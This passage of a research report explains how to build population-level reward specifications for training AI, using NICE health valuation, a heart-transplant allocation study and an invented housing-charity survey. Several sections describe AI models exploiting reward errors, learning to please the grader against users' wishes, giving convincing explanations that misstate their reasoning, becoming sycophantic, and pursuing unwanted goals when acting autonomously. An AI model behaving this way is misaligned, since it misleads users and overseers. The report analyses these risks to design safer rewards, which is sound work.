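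Severity weights are a less reliable buffer. They depend on how many future QALYs patients lose to their condition under current treatment. NICE multiplies the QALY gain by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of what they would otherwise expect, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. Most cases depend on the percentage, and the new values usually change it too little to cross a cut-off. In a study of 57 decisions, including 18 chosen because they qualified for extra weight or nearly did, the weight changed in only two.

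Both of those changes were large. The weight fell from 1.7 to 1.2 for a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy in children and for a treatment for advanced bowel cancer. That alone raises an ICER by 42%. If the bowel cancer treatment's QALY gain grew by the median for cancer medicines, its ICER would still be about 25% higher. Under a system of cut-offs, most small changes in the values don't affect the weight, but the few that cross a cut-off have a large effect.

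### Optimising an elicited function directly

An algorithm that optimises people's stated preferences has no such buffers unless someone builds them in. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* covers every step from questions to decisions, but only in simulation.

Earlier US consultations on organ allocation asked people which patient characteristics, such as blood type or distance from the donor, should count for more. The researchers object that such questions require the public to design the allocation mechanism. Someone may want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing which priority rule would achieve that. The researchers therefore asked people to compare results for the whole transplant system. In one comparison, the second option gained more years of life from each heart and had 692 fewer deaths a year among people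 waiting, but 55 fewer transplants for people from deprived areas.

The software chose each question to narrow down the weights that would fit the person's earlier answers. The 26 respondents needed about 40 comparisons each, ranging from 17 to 74. On average, each person's formula correctly predicted 75.8% of ten further choices. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts to maximise the resulting score. They trained it on data from January to March 2019 and tested it on the rest of that year.

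| | Average weight | Current US policy | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Best possible with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival while waiting | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
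| Transplant rate, patients from deprived areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of the best possible score | | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The optimised policy achieved 95% of the best possible policy's score, compared with 66% for current practice. This shows that the optimiser works well, since the best possible policy is computed with advance knowledge of which donors and patients will arrive. But it isn't evidence that the elicited function is good, because both policies were scored with that same function. A policy trained to maximise any reasonable function would usually score higher on it than a policy that experts designed for other purposes.

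Most of the improvement didn't depend on the survey either. Giving each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain, without using anyone's weights, reaches 92% and accounts for about nine tenths of the gain over current practice. The survey mainly improved fairness. Patients from deprived areas and patients who are hard to match did better under the optimised policy than under the simple rule, though the optimised policy gained about a tenth of a life year less per heart.

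The percentages also depend on where zero is set. The researchers chose the endpoints of the 0-to-1 scale for each outcome. The current policy scored 0.308 and the best possible one 0.466. If the scales had started lower, so that every policy scored 0.2 more, current practice would have come out at 76% and the optimised policy at 96%. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 29 percentage points to 20.

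The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up after eight comparisons on average, and the researchers excluded them. Those who finished disagreed about how much survival while waiting should count, giving it an average weight of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Someone who cared about little besides survival while waiting would see almost no benefit from the new policy, which raises that survival rate by 0.1 percentage points. The researchers present the mean as one of several ways to combine the weights, and their method would work with others.

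### Why a small error matters more under strong optimisation

Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation estimates the years gained. Suppose 10 waiting patients would each gain exactly 8 years, and the estimates are right on average but typically off by 2 years in either direction. If an allocator picks the patient with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that patient's gain by about 3.1 years on average. With 100 patients, the average overestimate is 5 years. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours patients whose errors happen to be positive, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate than before. Economists call this effect the winner's curse.

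If the simulation scores each transplant with the same estimates that the policy uses to choose patients, as the paper's description suggests, some of the rise from 4.53 to 10.10 life years may be overestimation. Scoring the chosen patients with a separate set of estimates would test this.

In a NICE evaluation, an error in the value set changes a treatment's ICER roughly in proportion. If a treatment costs £5,000 a year and truly gains 0.20 QALYs, but the value set gives it only 0.18, its ICER comes out at £27,800 instead of £25,000. The committee evaluates one treatment at a time, and the score does not change the treatment itself.

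Training a language model on a reward magnifies errors much more. For the standard objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal solution is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The reward is in the exponent, so any error in the reward is too. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model gives them equally often, but annotators choose the more confident one 55% of the time. The fitted reward will then be ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher for the confident answer.

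| Strength of optimisation (β) | How often the trained model gives the confident answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 98% |

A five-point bias in the survey has become nearly a rule. People who judge answers could easily have such a bias, because AI judges often reversed their verdict when Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer sound more assertive.

Rare errors can be even more harmful. Suppose all responses deserve the same score, but the reward model scores one in a thousand, of a kind the annotators never saw, 3 points too high and scores the rest correctly. The average error is 0.003 points, which no ordinary accuracy test would detect. The trained model gives the overrated response 2% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 5.

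Valuation researchers judge a statistical model partly by its average prediction error across health states. That suits a value set, because overvaluing a health state doesn't cause patients to move into it. But average accuracy on the starting AI model's responses is a poor guide to how well a reward will work, because training moves the AI model towards whatever the reward overrates. A developer needs to check the reward on the trained model's responses, and check it again as training changes them.

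Lowering β limits the damage from errors in the reward, but also limits how much the model learns from the parts that are right. The best setting depends on how large the errors are, which the comparisons used to fit the reward can't fully reveal. For example, if all the annotators share a bias, the fitted reward will include that bias and agree with them perfectly.

### Fixed rewards and more capable models

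In these calculations, the model shifts towards responses that the grader overrates, without representing where the score comes from. A more capable model could learn to predict what the grader will score highly and produce that, even when it also predicts that users want something else.

When a reward is built from a survey, the reward model is the grader and represents the survey's respondents. If training teaches a system to side with the grader, the system may follow the reward model even where it misrepresents the respondents and the system could have told what they meant. A better survey would reduce these errors, but it would not stop such a system from exploiting those that remain.

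Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues on philosophical grounds that any fixed target will eventually fail, however good the data behind it, partly because AI systems change the world in which people stated their preferences. In his example, a system is trained to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. The original preference for clarity no longer separates honest explanations from invented ones, and collecting more clarity ratings would not help.

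He also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure and so no correct weighting. Health valuation is a partial counterexample. Most people can say how many years of life they would give up to avoid pain or immobility, and a health service can use the answers. These answers don't prove that a correct weighting exists, but a public decision may only need a weighting that people can inspect and dispute.

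Spizzirri cites 2025 research by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that the problem already exists. In that study, leading models that could act on their own pursued unwanted goals far more often than supervised tests had suggested. This shows that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, but it doesn't show that errors in preference data caused the unwanted behaviour.

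Spizzirri accepts that a fixed target is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. He objects to targets that stay fixed while the system's abilities and surroundings change. Regular revision would help, but its speed matters. England used values from the 1990s for about three decades, and committees had time to notice where the numbers gave odd results. A system in training can exploit an error in its reward long before the next survey, so revision has to be combined with checks during the training run and a way to stop it.

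## A procedure for building a population-level reward specification

Checks during training can catch a reward that goes wrong, but someone still has to build the reward in a form that people can inspect and dispute. The thirteen steps below are original to this report. Nobody has tested them together, and most of the evidence for them comes from health surveys.

All the steps use the same example, a housing charity that wants to train an AI system to answer tenants' questions, for example about an eviction letter. The charity and all its figures are invented.

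### Thirteen steps

1. State which decisions the reward will govern. The charity's reward covers how the assistant answers tenants, but not which tenants get a human adviser. NICE keeps health values separate from the price it will pay per QALY, so a critic can find the part they object to. The separation may hold less well for AI, since training a model on tenancy advice can also change how it answers other questions.

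2. Define what respondents will judge, and at what levels. The charity describes an answer by accuracy, completeness, clarity, honesty about uncertainty and freedom from pressure, each at three levels from best (1) to worst (3). An answer coded 11113 is faultless except that it pushes the tenant towards one course of action. As with the EQ-5D, a short list lets the charity print every value but leaves things out. Health surveys offer little help with choosing the attributes. Almost everyone agrees that more pain is worse, while people disagree about whether a longer or friendlier answer is better. The charity leaves such matters of taste to each user's settings.

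3. Name the population and the standpoint. The charity asks adults in general, plus extra tenants, what the assistant should give to anyone who sends such a question. Sweden's two value sets differ by more than 0.5 on the worst state, so this choice can matter a great deal. No survey can settle which standpoint is right.

4. Choose at least two elicitation methods. The charity's main task adapts the time trade-off. One assistant gives answers of kind 11113 to all of a person's next 20 questions, while another gives faultless answers to some and no answer to the rest. A respondent who finds 16 faultless answers as good as the 20 pushy ones gives 11113 a value of 16/20, or 0.8. Getting no answer is the zero. For answers worse than none, the interviewer adds 20 faultless answers to the first side, as the composite time trade-off adds healthy years, so the lowest possible value is −1. The second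 task is a plain choice between two real answers. The software also records how long each choice takes, since Halpern and colleagues report that response times can carry information about strength of preference.

Different methods often give different results. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people judged four AI models in several ways. Their ratings and hypothetical bids favoured the same model 72% of the time, but their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time. Nobody has a rule for deciding which method to trust, and the new UK value set relies on one method to avoid the problems of blending two. The charity therefore keeps the two sets of answers apart and uses the choices as a check.

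5. Pilot the questions and the interviewers. EuroQol's pilots revealed that most answers fell on six values. The charity has even more to find out, because its main task is new and assumes that all 20 questions matter equally. Since there is no agreed pass mark for a pilot, the charity has to set its own.

6. Draw the sample, and count who declines or drops out. Census quotas can miss traits that affect the answers, such as religion. Simulated respondents have been a poor substitute. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o played each participant, read that person's four conversations and picked their favourite model 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings matched their favourite 69% of the time. A current model might do better.

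7. Fix the rules for excluding answers and choosing a statistical model before the interviews start. Rowen and colleagues did this for the UK value set. They also needed their steering group's approval to continue after the pilot and again at about 20%, 40% and 60% of the data. Rules fixed in advance can still be bad ones.

8. Choose the aggregation rule and defend it in writing. Means, medians and rewards fitted to choices can rank the same two options differently. The theory explains what each rule assumes about comparing people, but it can't show which assumption is right.

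9. Publish the individual answers, the margins of error and the results for subgroups. Each answer needs an anonymous label for the person who gave it, which Anthropic's HH data lack. Publication has a cost, since a person's ten answers together with their age, town and religion may identify them.

10. Have outsiders re-run the analysis before anyone adopts the result. Reviewers with the raw data and code found faults in the first English value set that peer review had not caught. Independence is hard to achieve in a small field, however. Rowen and colleagues list Manski, a critic of the first study, on the new study's steering group, but the chair of their independent quality control team was Mark Oppe, the lead author of the paper on EuroQol's own pilots.

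11. Work out who loses. Re-running NICE's past decisions showed which kinds of medicine stood to lose. The charity can train a trial model on the new reward and compare its answers with the current assistant's for each group of tenants. This is weaker evidence than the NICE exercise, in which only the values changed, because two training runs can also differ by chance.

12. Adopt the result through a named body that is free to refuse it. NICE turned one value set down, and the UK plan made clear that choosing a value set did not commit NICE or the health department to using it. The charity has trustees who can decide. Commercial developers usually have no outside body with this role, and a board that approves its own company's reward gives weaker assurance.

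13. Set a date for review. England used values from the 1990s for about three decades. Wishes about AI may change slowly too: 92% of the PRISM-X participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences about two years later. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited their statement when they had the chance, although the edits were small on average.

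### The charity's survey in numbers

Five attributes at three levels give 3⁵ = 243 possible descriptions. The best level subtracts nothing, so each attribute needs two coefficients, and ten coefficients determine all 243 values. If leaving out a detail subtracts 0.15 and slightly unclear wording subtracts 0.25, an answer with only those two flaws, coded 12211, has a value of 1 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.60.

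This formula assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each problem. Testing that assumption for every pair of problems takes 40 more coefficients (ten pairs of attributes, with four combinations of levels in each), which is manageable with so few attributes and levels.

The charity interviews 1,000 people, who value ten descriptions each. Everyone values 11113 and 12211. The other eight come from one of eight sets, so 64 further descriptions get 125 answers each. If the answers for a description have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its mean value is

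0.5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.016

when all 1,000 people value it, and about 0.045 when 125 people do. For a subgroup of 50 tenants it is about 0.07, so the charity needs extra interviews with any group it is particularly worried about.

Now suppose respondents value 11113, the faultless but pushy answer, as follows:

| Respondents | Value of 11113 |
|---|---|
| 550 who barely mind the pressure | 0.8 |
| 250 who mind it more | 0.4 |
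| 200 who would rather have no answer | −0.5 |

The mean is 0.44, the median is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The gap of 0.36 between the mean and median is about 23 times the standard error. More interviews would reduce the standard error but not the gap. The mean and median of a set of numbers can differ by up to one standard deviation, which here is about 32 standard errors.

To keep the comparison simple, assume everyone values 12211 at 0.60. The charity's rule then decides which answer ranks first:

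| Rule | 11113 | 12211 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.60 | 12211 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.60 | 11113 |
| Share of choices | 55% | 45% | 11113 |

Training can turn this into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives the two kinds of answer equally often, and the charity uses the values as rewards with an optimisation strength, β, of 10. In the idealised solution, the trained model gives 12211 rather than 11113 about 83% of the time with means and 12% of the time with medians. An error of two standard errors in the mean for 11113 would only change the 83% to 78% or 87%.

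The median is also less stable here. If 60 of the 550 people had answered 0.4 instead of 0.8, the median would drop from 0.80 to 0.40, while the mean would fall by only 0.024. But the mean gives extra influence to the 200 people who would rather have no answer, because they object so strongly. The charity has to say whether it thinks they should have that extra influence.

### Whether a few attributes can describe an answer

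One objection is that answers have too many qualities for any short list, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives this some support. In the PRISM data, people's stated priorities matched overall profiles of attributes, but on average were almost unrelated to the text features researchers had designed to represent those attributes. Counting words like "perhaps" may therefore be a poor way to measure honesty about uncertainty, so the charity would need people, or an AI model checked against people, to assign the levels.

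The charity's second task partly tests whether the list of attributes is complete. If the ten coefficients correctly predict choices between real answers about as often as people make the same choice when asked again, the list captures most of what matters to respondents. If the predictions are much less accurate, the charity should add attributes or give up the table.

But a mismatch may also reveal something the charity does not want to reward. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in an opening answer increased by 57% the odds that a person would choose it. Models trained on people's preferences wrote longer answers and became more sycophantic, flattering users and avoiding disagreement. An ordinary reward model learns from the choices to reward these habits, whereas a table with no attribute for length or flattery rewards them only if they mislead whoever assigns the levels. This defence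 works best for a narrow task, because five attributes would leave out too much for an assistant that also writes poems and comforts the bereaved.

### Preferences as the wrong target

A reward specification may be the wrong thing to maximise even if it describes people's preferences perfectly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most leave human values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against this practice.

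They begin with the main theoretical argument for adding up preferences, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that people share the same beliefs about the risks, and that the system must prefer A to B whenever everyone does. The system then has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

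U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the theorem's premises. People find some options incomparable, so no single utility function represents all their preferences. People also construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Even if the theorem applied, someone would have to justify comparing one person's utility with another's to set the weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' practical argument is that surveys may collect the wrong kind of preference. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should do so, given copyright holders' claims. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, averaging their harm ratings will make it look acceptable. They conclude that the preferences researchers collect are evidence of what we care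 about, not the goal itself. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that standard training treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

They propose replacing preferences with standards suited to an AI system's role and negotiated by the people affected. For example, a good assistant would help a person think through a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. Negotiators may find it easier to agree on such standards than on a single scale for comparing all outcomes.

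The charity's procedure can accommodate much of this criticism. Its question is about a role (what a good tenancy adviser should say), and the trustees treat the survey as evidence when they decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as planning a trip. Tenancy advice is a borderline case, since choosing between fighting an eviction and keeping the peace with a landlord can be a real dilemma. The attribute "freedom from pressure" helps only if the assistant leaves that choice to the tenant.

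*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a fair negotiation may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them, so developers need a fixed set of prohibitions that no agreement can override. That seems right for the worst cases, but someone must still choose the prohibitions, and a survey can at least measure how many people disagree with those choices.

### Rules, or several rewards, instead of one number

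A developer could also write rules in plain language, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Rules are easier to debate than coefficients, but they often leave the difficult trade-off unsettled. Spizzirri points out that "be helpful and harmless" describes a conflict without resolving it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise both approaches. A preference ranking can't distinguish a person who puts career first out of ambition from one who does so under social pressure, while a vague written rule can lead an AI moderator to ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They want models that record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values, but they admit these models are still mostly theoretical.

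They also argue that researchers can't choose which comparisons to ask about without some theory of what people value. This applies to the charity's second step, because the list of five attributes is a claim about what makes advice good. The charity should publish its reasons for the list along with the coefficients.

Keeping a separate reward for each attribute would make the conflicts visible. However, as Spizzirri argues, the system must eventually give one answer, so somebody still has to weigh the attributes, pick arbitrarily or refer each case to a person. The charity could refer hard cases to its advisers, but not every question.

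A specification can combine rules with coefficients. Suppose the charity forbids any answer at level 3 for accuracy, meaning an error that could make a tenant lose their home. This removes 81 of the 243 descriptions, so the coefficients only have to rank the other 162. The trustees could also forbid level 3 for pressure, which would end the dispute over 11113, but they would be siding with the 200 people who would rather have no answer against the 550 who barely mind the pressure.

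### Targets that age

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when people's circumstances change but their AI assistants keep reflecting old values. At any time, some set of values, E, suits the circumstances best. At each step, a person's values, V, move a fraction w of the way towards E through experience, and a fraction α towards M, the assistant's picture of that person's values. M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V.

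Leave out the model's other two influences, neighbours and random exploration, and let E move by a steady amount v at each step. These rules then imply that people's values settle at a fixed distance behind E:

distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, people lag three times as far behind as they would without the assistant. If the assistant's picture never updates, λ is 0 and the distance keeps growing. With w at 0.1, people's values then change only a third as fast as their circumstances. (The formula and numbers are worked out here from the model's rules.)

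The model assumes that one set of values suits the circumstances best and that assistants pull people towards their past selves, so it illustrates a risk without measuring it. Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt. The nearest equivalent for a population-level reward is to review it regularly.

Spizzirri also applies his point about transparency to consent, arguing that a system that learns to build emotional rapport may get users to approve things they would otherwise have refused. A new survey with the old questions may therefore not be enough, and the charity's review should reconsider the list of attributes as well as the coefficients.

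### People whom the AI has changed

Reviewing the specification depends on new survey answers being better evidence than old ones. They may not be, because many respondents will have used the system by the time of the review, and it may have changed what they want.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of an AI model that sought or avoided a personal relationship, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. People did not find these versions more helpful overall, but they were sadder when the conversations ended. A reward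 based on first impressions would overstate how much people like this behaviour, and one based on how much they want to continue could reward attachment.

Flattery raises a similar problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

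Shorter contact can also have an effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI system were more likely to choose one over a human next time. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 200 adults, found that a brief conversation with a chatbot temporarily moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that were still present after about two weeks, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up. These results don't show that ordinary use changes a whole population's values. The PRISM-X participants mostly stood by their old statements even though the share using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%.

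Some of this influence is welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a change in preferences by whether the person endorses it on reflection, whether it rests on good information and whether it is free of manipulation. They add that asking people about their preferences also shapes those preferences, so even the charity's interview influences them.

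The charity can at least measure its own assistant's effect. Before each review, it could randomly give some respondents a month with the assistant and have the rest wait. Suppose the mean value of 11113 is 0.44 among those who waited and 0.60 among those who used it. The difference would show that using the assistant makes people more tolerant of pressure, and interviewers could ask why. Perhaps the pushy advice turned out well, or people got used to it. The charity should not raise the reward for pushy answers until it knows which. The respondents will have to be people who are new to the charity's assistant, because people who are new to AI altogether are becoming rare. In PRISM-X, the share of participants who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1% in about two years.
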